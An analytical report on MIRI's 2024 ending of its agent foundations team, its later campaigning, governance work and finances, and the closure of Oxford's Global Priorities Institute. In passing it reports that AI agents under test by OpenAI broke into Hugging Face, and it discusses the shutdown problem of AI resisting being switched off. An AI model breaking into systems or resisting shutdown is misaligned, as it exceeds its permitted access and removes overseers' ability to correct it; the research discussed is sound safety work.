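MIRI named only one departing member, Scott Garrabrant, main author of "Logical Induction", and did not say how many others left. Abram Demski also left. His main research programme, on what he calls *tiling agents*, studies a good example of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about.

An AI acting in the real world might be able to rewrite its own code, so it has to account for how doing so would change it. A chess program doesn't have to model itself, because no move can change the program. Demski asks when an agent that might rewrite itself would preserve its desirable properties, especially those that make it safe. The agents "tile" if each one creates a successor that shares these properties, as a pattern repeats across a tiled floor.

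Suppose an AI that never deceives its operators is considering a replacement for its planning code and wants the new version to be honest too. The AI could perhaps check what the new version would do in each situation, provided it is no more intelligent than the old one. This is impossible for a much more intelligent version, because an agent that could predict all its decisions would already be as capable. Demski explained in the discussion of his post on leaving MIRI that this is the central difficulty. Copying is easy by comparison. The AI has to trust a successor it can't predict in detail, so it must rely on general principles, such as an understanding of the successor's goals.

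Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows how hard this can be. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove from a fixed set of axioms that an action is safe, and it is designing a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor in advance, the AI must prove that any action these axioms prove safe really is safe. But according to the theorem, a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only when it can already prove the statement itself. The AI can therefore guarantee only the conclusions it can prove itself, one by one, and cannot approve the successor's reasoning in general. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would have to give its own successor even weaker axioms.

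One possible solution is to require high confidence instead of proof. This is partly why methods like Garrabrant's, which assign probabilities to unproved statements, are appealing. Demski also wants to apply the theory to people, who will have to decide when they can justifiably trust an AI more intelligent than they are.

Arb Research, which publishes an annual review of technical AI safety, describes how agent foundations is supposed to help. Researchers would first work out what it means for any agent to be aligned, whatever it is made of. They would then find out which kinds of safe agent are impossible and what conditions the others must meet, and eventually use this knowledge to design AI that stays safe when it reflects on itself. This research is a long way from producing a working system, so its value depends heavily on how much time is left.

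### How MIRI decided

Soares and Yudkowsky had set the team up and, in MIRI's word, "sponsored" it. As AI advanced, they grew more pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time, and moved on to other priorities. MIRI's leaders each had a budget for the research they favoured, so the team probably depended on the two men more than an ordinary department depends on its managers. Apparently nobody else at MIRI was willing to take over as its sponsor.

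MIRI's senior leadership considered two ways to keep the researchers. The first was to give the team a new focus. MIRI did not say what that focus would be, but Lisa Thiergart, the research manager, had suggested in January that MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for regulating AI. That work would have given the team a part in the new strategy, although people who had spent years on the logic of self-reference might not have wanted to do it or been good at it.

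The second option was fiscal sponsorship, which would have made the team an independent group with its own restricted funding. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The leaders decided that parting ways "made the most sense" but did not explain what was wrong with the other options. A lack of money does not seem to have forced the decision, since MIRI still had substantial reserves. MIRI praised the team for "stellar work" and for a real attempt at one of humanity's most important challenges.

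In the same newsletter, MIRI reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which had aimed to solve alignment in four years. MIRI found this extremely concerning as a sign of how seriously OpenAI took safety. The comparison with MIRI's own change of strategy is awkward, but less damaging than it looks. OpenAI was building the systems that its team was meant to make safe, and Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said it had struggled to get enough computing power. MIRI was not building powerful AI, and its leaders doubted that its alignment research would be ready in time, however well they supported it.

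### Demski's account

Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, posted on 8 August 2024, is the fullest account by a member of the team. By then he had been out of work for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the process that led to the team's end and, later, on applying for grants and jobs. MIRI's leaders must therefore have been discussing the team's future well before June, and quite possibly when they wrote in April that they were still supporting technical research.

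Demski had not yet secured any funding. He had mostly stopped worrying about it, for the sake of his "sanity & happiness", and gone back to research. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on with roughly what he had been doing, so some of MIRI's staff did not share its loss of hope in the work.

He also opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters make regular payments to someone whose work they like. He did not expect it to become his main income, but he preferred the idea of support from many people who valued his work to repeatedly justifying it in grant applications. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level then available to earn a salary. That level seems to have been $50 a month, so he would have needed 200 supporters to earn the $10,000 a month that another reader gave as a full researcher's pay. Readers urged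 him to add more expensive levels, and somebody promptly signed up at $500 a month, though he would still have needed 20 supporters at that level to earn $10,000.

Soares had expected MIRI's secrecy to speed up research, but Demski thought it had slowed the work significantly, because outsiders could not respond to it. Demski felt somewhat burned out by highly secretive work and found it hard to see how such work could affect the future. He wrote that there had always been an idea at MIRI that "something would happen" if the researchers found something good enough, but it was unclear, at least to him, what this would be.

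He still thought some research should stay private, mainly work that might make AI more dangerous, but he planned to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public. His testimony matters because he had worked under the policy and did not oppose secrecy in principle. But it is one person's impression, written soon after he lost his job.

### What is a pause for?

MIRI's announcement puzzled some of its supporters on LessWrong. One commenter understood why the team no longer fitted an organisation that mainly campaigned for a pause in AI development. But a pause is useful because it gives people time to do something, and MIRI had declined even to host researchers working on problems it thought humanity needed to solve. The commenter asked how Garrabrant and Demski were "going to eat", and whether MIRI should keep its name when it wanted to ban research into machine intelligence.

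A MIRI staff member, presumably Rob Bensinger, since another commenter calls him Rob, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more kinds of it in future. He said its leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the research existed. He said MIRI was open to alignment work and other work, and to projects whether or not they needed a pause to be useful. Someone then asked him which alignment projects might qualify, and whether MIRI was setting an unusually high bar for them.

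In his reply, he addresses the charge that MIRI had given up on alignment altogether, but he does not explain why MIRI turned down fiscal sponsorship. MIRI could have held other people's money for the research even if it had little hope that the research would succeed. But a sponsor takes on legal responsibilities and administrative work, and its reputation is tied to the project's, so MIRI may have had good reasons to refuse.

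The leaders' reasoning about time has a deeper problem. If AGI is ten years away and the research needs twenty, the research will come too late, and campaigning for a halt looks like a better use of effort. But if the campaign delays AGI by another twenty years, the research will be ready ten years before AGI arrives. MIRI's main reason for ending the research is therefore weakest if its campaign succeeds.

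MIRI could point out that someone can restart the research after a halt begins, but the people who understand it may have found other careers by then. Soares and Yudkowsky would also say that the job should go to people whose intelligence has been enhanced. The commenter anticipated this and replied that such people would benefit from as much earlier work as possible. Another commenter doubted that enhancement would be safe either. Humans often look down on those who are less intelligent, and genetically enhanced children who faced jealousy and bullying might come to dislike everyone else.

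Another reader argued that the aim should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment. A ten-year halt in which researchers make two important discoveries a year yields twenty discoveries, while a halt of any length with no research yields none. On this view, campaigning for a pause while neglecting research makes sense only if the pause is nearly complete and lasts indefinitely. However, the formula doesn't show that MIRI was wrong to drop this team. If MIRI's leaders were right that the team's work was producing very little of use, ending it would hardly reduce the total.

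The central question, then, is whether agent foundations works, and MIRI has never settled this in public. One reader asked for a post-mortem on the whole programme. A MIRI employee later called the work a clear success, which is hard to reconcile with closing the team unless the employee meant that the research was good but too slow.

### The critic who changed sides

Another early critic had written an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team. The critic argued that the research might be crucial and should be ready for a period when AI could do much of the alignment work but was not yet too dangerous to use. Researchers with well-developed theories and clearly stated problems could then progress very quickly, while people starting from nothing might waste the opportunity.

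The critic never published the letter, and after talking more with the team concluded that the researchers would be better off in their own institution, where they could raise money, choose their research and control their budget. At MIRI they had been "crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work". Someone else noted that a separate group could also approach funders who disliked MIRI's politics, while MIRI could take more controversial positions without affecting the researchers.

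By the time of the June announcement, the former critic had spent a few weeks helping the researchers find a fiscal sponsor and advising them on how to form an organisation. This looked likely to work for most of them, but they had not agreed on a leader or a shared programme. Two commenters thought that an umbrella organisation for individual researchers would be a sensible start, and that nobody should force them to agree on an agenda.

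The argument for independence is persuasive for the long run, because a team whose managers expect it to fail is in a weak position whenever they set budgets. But the researchers became independent before they had secure funding, and Demski was still looking for money in August. MIRI could have eased this problem by hosting the team until it found a sponsor.

### Where the researchers went

According to MIRI, the team's members left to continue their work as independent researchers. In 2026 Demski was still working on alignment theory and teaching it to newcomers. Garrabrant's later work is harder to trace, as is that of the engineers who left after the 2017–2020 programme failed.

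Much of the money for this kind of theory has come from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the grants that a panel of evaluators recommended to him that year. Several were for agent foundations or closely related research:

| Recipient | Amount recommended | Charity receiving the money |
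|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | Half through MIRI, half through Ashgro |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) | $244,000 in two grants | Ashgro |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 | Ashgro |

These add up to about $1.5 million, or 4% of the $34.3 million recommended in the round. Arb Research lists Wentworth, Lorell and Sam Eisenstat among researchers on *natural abstractions*, a theory of how different minds form concepts and whether they can translate each other's concepts. Vanessa Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is trying to build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI.

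Eisenstat was probably one of the unnamed members of MIRI's team. MIRI was to receive half of his grant on his programme's behalf, an arrangement much like the one it had rejected for the team a year earlier. This somewhat supports the staff member's prediction that MIRI would sponsor more alignment research. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares were among the six evaluators on the round's main panel, which recommended $251,000 of the grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not publish how each evaluator judged each project, so we can't tell whether either man favoured Eisenstat's.

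Neither Demski nor Garrabrant has a separate entry in the list, though a group could have paid them from its own grant. The listed projects are independent of MIRI but have relied a good deal on one donor.

### AFFINE

AFFINE looks much like the umbrella organisation that commenters had discussed in 2024, and may have grown out of those efforts. A separate panel for projects related to freedom recommended $161,000 of AFFINE's $244,000 in 2025 funding. The main panel recommended only $43,000, and the rest was based on an average of all the evaluators' views.

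In 2026 AFFINE held its first seminar, a month-long retreat in the Czech Republic for thirty people. Mateusz Bagiński created the event. The mentors included Demski, Kosoy and Jan Kulveit, who had run FHI's COVID-19 forecasting project. According to *AFFINE a retrospective*, the organisers wanted participants to look for better ways of framing the alignment problem, without any pressure to produce results within the month. At first the participants did not believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped to tell them plainly that nobody expected significant progress in a month.

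There were too few good mentors for everyone, so participants mostly taught one another, using an app to show which topics they could explain. A month later, they rated how strongly they would recommend the seminar at an average of 9.1 out of 10, and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. These scores show that participants valued the seminar, but they are weak evidence that it will lead to better research, which the organisers said would take much longer than a month.

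The organisers also have a new version of the argument that theory should be ready for AI-assisted research. AI is now very good at mathematics and programming when the problem is precise and a computer can check the answer. Demski told them that with a recent version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress" in a new way. The organisers expect AI to remain weaker at deciding which questions to ask, so they expect progress to depend increasingly on the few people who understand what the problem is. If they are right, the work that MIRI thought too slow in 2024 is now faster, and researchers who know the subject are more valuable. But AI might also learn to frame problems well, and then these researchers would lose their advantage.

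Some of the participants worked in governance or public communication, or wanted to. The organisers first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar, but later decided to invite such people deliberately. Several of these participants had found the seminar much more useful than events about governance. MIRI had separated its theorists from its campaigners two years earlier, and AFFINE now wants to bring theorists and campaigners together.

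It has much less money to do this with. In *AFFINE Event Prep*, on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, the three core organisers asked for enough to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they prepared the next event. Manifund's record of the account shows one donation to the project, of $10,000, which is less than $1,700 a month each if split equally. They have scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and would like to start a longer fellowship. Eventually they hope to build a permanent hub that can support several research organisations.

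## What has MIRI done since, and how secure is it?

When MIRI parted with its theorists in mid-2024, it was still hiring people to carry out its new strategy. It now has a communications team, which warns the public and policymakers about superintelligence, and a Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could stop anyone from building it. MIRI also supports a small amount of alignment research.

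### A slow start

At the start of 2024 the communications team had two members, Rob Bensinger, who had done most of MIRI's communications work since 2014, and Gretta Duleba, who had joined full-time in September 2023. Duleba hired Harlan Stewart in February and two writers, Joe Rogero and Mitchell Howe, in late April. Towards the end of the year she stopped managing the team to work with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Duncan Sabien, who was already at MIRI, took over some of her duties.

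Howe admits in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published. They had planned to launch a new website in 2024, but it was not ready until early 2025. They had trouble with web developers and changed their strategy partway through, but the biggest problem was the writing. MIRI was used to writing for technically minded readers, and its writers made many false starts trying to be both approachable and exact.

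The staff also disagreed about their audience. Senior staff had spent years watching clever readers misunderstand MIRI's arguments, and wanted to guard against those mistakes. The new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences, who might struggle with a technical argument. Each side often doubted that the other's approach would work. By the spring, Duleba thought this disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything, so she talked at length with people who knew varying amounts about AI to see how they responded to the argument. Rogero tried services for testing messages quickly.

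When MIRI announced the new strategy, one commenter warned that campaigning might need very different people from research. The first year partly supported this warning. MIRI hired people with the right experience, but took months to agree with them on how to write for the public. Howe wrote that in 2025 the team would deliberately err in the other direction by publishing on time, even when it was not fully satisfied with the wording.

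### The book

MIRI's largest project so far is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published on 16 September 2025. They argue that nobody understands modern AI systems well enough to control what goals they develop, and conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

According to MIRI, the book reached seventh on the *New York Times* weekly combined nonfiction bestseller list and eighth on the hardcover list. MIRI did not expect to make money from it, and by December 2025 had spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book had brought in. By June 2026 there were editions in seven other languages, including Spanish, Korean and Japanese.

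The endorsements came from people who rarely agree, including the actor Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recalled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026).

Reviewers were divided. MIRI itself reported that some journalists called the book a must-read while others dismissed it. In *Asterisk*, Clara Collier found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but much less coherent. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offered almost no empirical evidence. The objection is serious, although they have an interest in the answer because they run Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work. They note at the start of the paper that their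 critics expect the company's work to destroy the world. Someone defending the book online replied that an argument about a machine nobody has built yet must rely partly on logic. That is true, but it does not justify the near-certainty of the book's title, because a long chain of reasoning can fail at any step.

The book's influence is harder to judge than its sales. MIRI says that several members of Congress described the book as a valuable influence on their thinking, and that its own meetings with policymakers had become more productive than a year before. MIRI does not name these members or say what they did differently. It wrote that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence.

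### Designing a halt

The Technical Governance Team first asked whether anyone could enforce a worldwide halt. Developers need very large numbers of specialised chips to train the most advanced models, and few companies can make them, so inspectors might be able to track the chips. Much of the team's work is about how to do this. In 2024 and 2025 its members also joined the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, hoping to make the rules cover the risk that an AI system pursues goals of its own.

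In late 2025 the team published a comparison of four ways that governments might respond as AI overtakes people. *Summary AI governance to avoid extinction* describes them roughly as follows:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries together build the legal and technical means to shut down unsafe AI, and may stop the most advanced development entirely |
| US National Project | The United States races to build superintelligence and takes control of AI development worldwide |
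| Light-Touch | Governments largely leave AI companies to regulate themselves |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold back their rivals' AI projects by sabotaging them or threatening to |

The team judged each scenario by the risk of several kinds of catastrophe, including loss of control over AI and its misuse by malicious or reckless people. According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), the team thought the risk was acceptable only under a halt. This isn't independent support for the new strategy, since MIRI had already been calling for a halt for two years. The comparison is more useful for its account of how each alternative could go wrong, which readers can check for themselves.

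In November 2025 the team published a draft international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The team developed it from a shorter treaty it had written with Soares, Yudkowsky and others for the book's website. MIRI wanted to show that governments could enact a halt. A draft can show which obligations governments would have to accept and how they might check on one another, but not whether they would sign it.

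That December, MIRI admitted that the team was only beginning to work on the practical details. For example, it had not yet determined which laws would be needed to make chip owners install tamper-proof monitoring, or what a government with only moderate political support could do immediately. Politicians would need this kind of detail before they could introduce a bill.

The team has grown more productive since then. It had six papers accepted for a 2026 workshop on technical AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. *Technical AI Governance research at MIRI* also announced a 2026 research fellowship with 5 to 20 places, depending on the strength of the applicants. MIRI says that officials and think-tank staff have praised the team's work, but again it does not name them.

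### MIRI in 2026

MIRI's leadership has been stable since 2023. Malo Bourgon is still chief executive, and Soares, his predecessor, is president. Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026) reported in October that Soares had not paid into his retirement account for ten years because of his fears about AI. In autumn 2026 Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed a policy statement on MIRI's behalf. Its author was Aaron Scher, a governance researcher who, according to MIRI, specialises in how countries could verify an agreement on AI.

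At the end of 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time members, counting Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI planned to hire more people in 2026, including someone to measure which messages worked. It also expected to produce less new material and to help other people use what it had already written.

It has nevertheless started at least two large projects. One, AI StopWatch, publishes news and commentary about AI every day. It covers extinction but also jobs, privacy and robots, because MIRI hopes readers who come for those subjects will stay for its views on the long-term danger. This is a change from 2024, when MIRI decided to prioritise lasting material over responses to the news.

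MIRI has also made progress on its need for a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky. It was looking for one in 2024, and Howe described the role as especially hard to fill. Soares and Bourgon now do much of this work themselves. All the staff appearances that MIRI highlighted in June 2026 were theirs, including a Harvard book talk by Soares and a Fox News segment with Bourgon. Soares also took part in a public debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended it by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence.

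In November 2026 MIRI launched a campaign called *Do not accept*, made with the agency Don't Panic. Its website imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to online without reading. Visitors read that they have "accepted", for instance, that AI is already escaping its makers' control and that nobody understands how it works. They can add their names to a list of people who refuse. MIRI reportedly planned to show the campaign's film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York.

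rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, welcomed the investment but doubted that the film would persuade anyone new. The film shows that extinction would be terrible, which most people already believe, without explaining why superintelligence would cause it. Viewers might not even know what superintelligence is, and could confuse it with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Another user thought the film was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone.

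Which of them is right depends on the film's purpose. The film is weak as an argument and fits badly with MIRI's old insistence on precise reasoning. It might still get worried people to sign up, and the website gives sources for most of its claims. MIRI could find out by comparing the number of signatures with what it spent, or by surveying viewers before and after the film, as it did with the audience at Soares's Harvard talk.

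### Savings and runway

The new strategy costs about as much as the old one did. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. At the end of 2024 MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserves and to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. At that rate, the reserves would last 2.3 to 2.5 years, just above the two years that MIRI tries to maintain.

This was better than MIRI had expected earlier in 2024, because it had spent less than planned that year and the shares and bonds that made up most of its reserves had risen in value. But MIRI did not know whether donors who had funded mathematics would also fund a political campaign. It had not held a fundraiser since 2019 and had relied mostly on large donations from 2020 and 2021.

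A year later, MIRI expected to have spent about $7.1 million and to have $10 million left. If the earlier projection was right, donations and investment returns in 2025 had covered only about $1.1 million of its spending before the fundraiser began. MIRI also planned to grow. Its middle estimate of spending for 2026 was $8 million, with about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research (mostly on governance), and $2.6 million for operations. At that rate, $10 million would last 15 months, or a year if spending reached the top of the projected range.

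MIRI therefore set out in December 2025 to raise $6 million, which would bring its reserves to two years' spending. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match the first $1.6 million dollar for dollar, so other donors needed to give $4.4 million. MIRI would lose any part of the matching grant that donors did not match by the end of the year. It also had a stretch target of $10 million, which would have let it hire faster and try more experiments.

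Early donations to the appeal were low, and one worried supporter extrapolated from them to a total of about $368,000 by the deadline, which would have cost MIRI more than $1.2 million of the grant. MIRI had received only $514,853 by Christmas Eve. Donors then gave almost $1.3 million in the last week of the year, including $582,427 on the final day. Donations reached $1.8 million, which secured the whole grant and brought the amount raised to $3.4 million, or 57% of the target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

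About 350 people donated. The 155 who had supported MIRI before gave 62% of the money, and 195 new donors gave the rest. MIRI called this the strongest fundraising result in its history, but that can be true only of its formal appeals, because its revenue in 2021 was $25.6 million. MIRI also suggested that a fall in cryptocurrency prices might have reduced donations.

Two much larger gifts arrived in early 2026. An anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the appeal. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the foundation Good Ventures, gave $10 million. Together with the appeal, these gifts came to $16.3 million:

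| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0 million | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| Individual donors to the appeal | $1.8 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million | 10% |

MIRI says that these donations roughly tripled its reserves. Added to the $10 million it had expected to have left, they would make about $26 million, closer to two and a half times as much. The difference may be due to rounding or other income. MIRI's accounts are consistent with the lower figure, showing net assets of $12.4 million at the end of 2025, before the two large gifts.

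The table below uses $26.3 million and assumes no further income after these gifts:

| Date | Reserves | Yearly spending | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024, as projected | $16 million | $6.5–7 million | 2.3–2.5 years |
| End of 2025, without the appeal | $10 million | $8–10 million | 1–1.3 years |
| With the appeal and the two gifts | $26.3 million | $8–10 million | 2.6–3.3 years |
| End of 2026, after a year's spending | $16.3–18.3 million | $8–10 million | 1.6–2.3 years |

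By December 2026 MIRI was probably about as secure as it had been two years earlier, or slightly less secure if the new campaign and new staff had pushed its spending towards $10 million. If its reserves did reach $30 million, it could keep operating for about five months longer. Either way, it is in no immediate danger of running out of money.

MIRI's longer-term position depends on whether someone makes another gift like Moskovitz's. The small donors gave less than a quarter of what MIRI now spends in a year, even with a matching offer and a bestselling book. But the appeal partly answered the question MIRI had asked in 2024. Many of its old supporters were willing to fund the new strategy, and so was one of the main philanthropists behind its earlier research grants.

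### What do donors get for their money?

The appeal also started an argument about whether MIRI tells donors enough. On the EA Forum, one commenter asked for a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over the past several years. The commenter understood that MIRI kept much of its research secret for safety reasons, but thought this was a poor way to raise substantial sums from the public. If some projects were too dangerous to describe, the commenter argued, MIRI could at least say what kind of work they were, how many hours they had taken and whether they had led to anything.

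A MIRI employee replied that people exaggerate the role of secrecy. MIRI does publish some lists of its work and some budget figures. It does not try to be exhaustive because it wants to be free to try unusual things that each have a small chance of success, without justifying every one. The employee said MIRI was asking for money only from donors who accept "high variance" and many failures in return for "the occasional home run." The employee thought donors who want to buy a specific, measurable result were right to give less.

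The commenter was not satisfied, arguing that other charities also run varied and speculative projects but still tell donors which ones succeeded and how they know. The commenter wanted to know which of MIRI's projects had been major successes, which failures had been reasonable risks at the time, and what the team's record showed about its ability to carry out the next project.

In the employee's personal view, the book and the agent foundations research were clear successes. The employee thought that projects needed an owner with an ambitious vision, that small, clear projects worked more often than large, vague ones, and that MIRI's staff were usually about right when they estimated a project's chance of success. The employee apologised that these lessons felt "sort of useless".

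The defence of risky projects is sound but incomplete. If a charity makes five independent bets that each have a 10% chance of paying off, there is a 59% chance that all five will fail, even if every one was worth making. But an incompetent charity would also fail five times, so donors can't tell the two apart from the results alone. They would need to know what MIRI expected from each project before it started. If its staff's forecasts really are accurate, MIRI could publish them after each project ends, along with the project's cost, while revealing very little sensitive information.

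The commenter's questions have also become easier for MIRI to answer since it changed strategy. MIRI had reasons to hide its alignment research, but a book and an advertising campaign are public, so it could say how much it spent on the book and how many copies were sold.

### Is a halt any closer?

MIRI has set itself a demanding standard by aiming for a worldwide halt. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, Howe explained that MIRI asks for a halt, possibly lasting decades, because it thinks nothing less would be enough, and not as a bargaining position from which to accept weaker regulation.

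By December 2026 no major power had agreed to this. *AISN #82*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that world leaders discussed AI that September at the United Nations General Assembly and again when Xi Jinping visited the White House, and that the United States and China then began a dialogue on AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A dialogue could lead to an agreement but is a long way from one. In a memo updated in October, MIRI collected statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures as evidence that China is willing to engage on global AI governance. This makes talks more promising, though a country can favour international rules without wanting to stop.

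Bernie Sanders held a forum in the US Senate in April 2026 on the existential threat of AI and the need for countries to cooperate. He told the audience that senators had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. He had some reason to exaggerate, since he was urging them to have one, but as a senator he was also in a good position to know.

The lack of a treaty is not strong evidence that MIRI chose badly. Bourgon had said from the beginning that its policy efforts would very probably fail, and less than three years is a short time to negotiate an agreement of this size. A better test is whether a halt has become more likely and, if so, whether MIRI helped.

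A halt seems to have become easier to discuss. MIRI told its readers that in June 2026 Anthropic supported having a way to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. This resembles the "off switch" that MIRI proposed in 2024, although MIRI wants development to stop until someone has solved alignment. In September public attention to the risk rose sharply, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

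MIRI can't claim much direct credit for the surge in September. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) traces it to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced on 9 September that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Other researchers then added warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This would have alarmed people even if MIRI had not published a book.

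MIRI may have influenced events less directly. It had been making the argument about extinction for two decades, and some of the people who spoke out in 2026 had probably read it. The book may also have made journalists quicker to take those people seriously, but *The AI Doc*, a documentary that sold about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, may have done the same. Two of MIRI's staff gave interviews for the film, but MIRI had no other part in making it.

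The best case for MIRI's work is that it was done early. Bourgon had wanted to prepare in case a serious accident changed policymakers' minds, and the governance team finished its draft agreement about eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials who became worried that summer could already read a detailed proposal. If governments start to negotiate limits on AI, observers should be able to see whether they use the draft's methods for tracking chips and checking compliance.

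## How have similar institutes fared?

FHI and MIRI belonged to a small group of institutes that study the largest risks to humanity's future. Three others in that group are similar enough to compare with them. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which was part of the same Oxford faculty as FHI, closed in 2025. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as an FHI team, became an independent nonprofit, and is still open. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which works on FHI's central subject at Cambridge, is also still open.

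### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private philanthropists, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Its first director was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher. GPI's researchers asked how people who want to do as much good as possible should choose between the world's problems if everyone's interests count equally. Like FHI's staff, they studied extinction and AI, but also economic growth, animal welfare and charitable giving.

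Much of the Global Priorities Institute's (GPI) work would have been familiar to a philosophy faculty. Its staff regularly published journal articles, which FHI had cared less about as time went on. GPI's farewell page lists staff papers in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, which are among the most prestigious journals in philosophy. GPI also held 20 academic workshops, organised memorial lectures in philosophy and economics, and trained young economists before they started their doctorates.

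Some of GPI's work challenged ideas that FHI had helped to spread. "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), by David Thorstad, criticised the idea that AI will improve itself until it is suddenly far more intelligent than people. Another researcher, Elliott Thornley, worked on the *shutdown problem*, which is how to design an AI that does useful work but lets people switch it off. MIRI had studied much the same problem in "Corrigibility". Thornley proposed an agent that has preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent can prefer doing its job well to doing it badly in the time it has, but it does not prefer a late shutdown to an early one, so it has no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

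GPI could also hire when FHI could not. The Global Priorities Institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* reports that four postdocs joined in autumn 2020, two in economics and two in philosophy. That autumn GPI also ran the hiring rounds that brought in three more philosophers, due to start about a year later. FHI's freeze began around the time of these rounds. GPI reported its own appointments soon after making them, so its report is better evidence that the freeze was aimed at FHI than a former FHI researcher's recollection.

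In November 2024 Ough noted that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a comparable organisation, had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy. That month GPI released new research agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology, and invited researchers to get in touch about working together. It closed eight months later, at the end of July 2025.

### Why did GPI close?

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) has not published a reason for its closure or said who made the decision, and Oxford does not seem to have either. In its farewell message, GPI wrote only that it had closed and that a community of interested researchers would continue many parts of its work.

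Greaves stepped down as GPI's director in 2022, and an acting director ran the institute until 2023. Eva Vivalt, an economist, then took leave from the University of Toronto to become director, as she explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. She resigned for personal reasons at about the time the new agendas came out. Adam Bales, one of the philosophers who had arrived in 2021, was to take over as acting director, which would make him GPI's fourth leader in roughly three years.

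Money may also have played a part. After its first grant, Open Philanthropy recommended £2,065,000 for GPI's running costs through Effective Ventures Foundation, an outside charity that had also received money for FHI's administration. It later recommended two more grants, together worth £2,395,000, through the charity and the University. With the money from 2018, the grants total about £6.5 million. By late 2024 funding had become harder to get, though GPI had always had other funders. GPI had also begun to run its fellowship for doctoral students less often, but Vivalt said this was because the programme took up too much of the researchers' time.

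GPI's leaders may also have become more willing to let it end. Under Vivalt, the institute put more effort into supporting researchers at other universities, especially in economics and psychology, and did less of that work itself, which she saw as a sign that the field had matured. People with this view might accept a closure more easily than FHI's staff did, because they expect the research to continue without a central institute. But GPI had just spent almost two years preparing its agendas, and writing them mainly for outsiders does not show that anyone at GPI was planning to close it.

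The public record does not show why GPI closed, but at least three explanations are plausible. The University or the Faculty could have ended it, its funders could have stopped paying, or its own leaders could have decided not to look for another permanent director. If the Faculty forced GPI out, it probably had a wider problem with institutes of this kind, but if GPI closed for lack of money or a director, its closure has little bearing on how the Faculty treated FHI.

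The tone of GPI's farewell is slight evidence that its ending was friendlier than FHI's. FHI's closing statement complained of "increasing administrative headwinds" from the Faculty, as Ough reported, and GPI's farewell made no such complaint. However, some people connected with GPI still had careers at Oxford, including Greaves, who remains a professor there, so they had good reason to be tactful.

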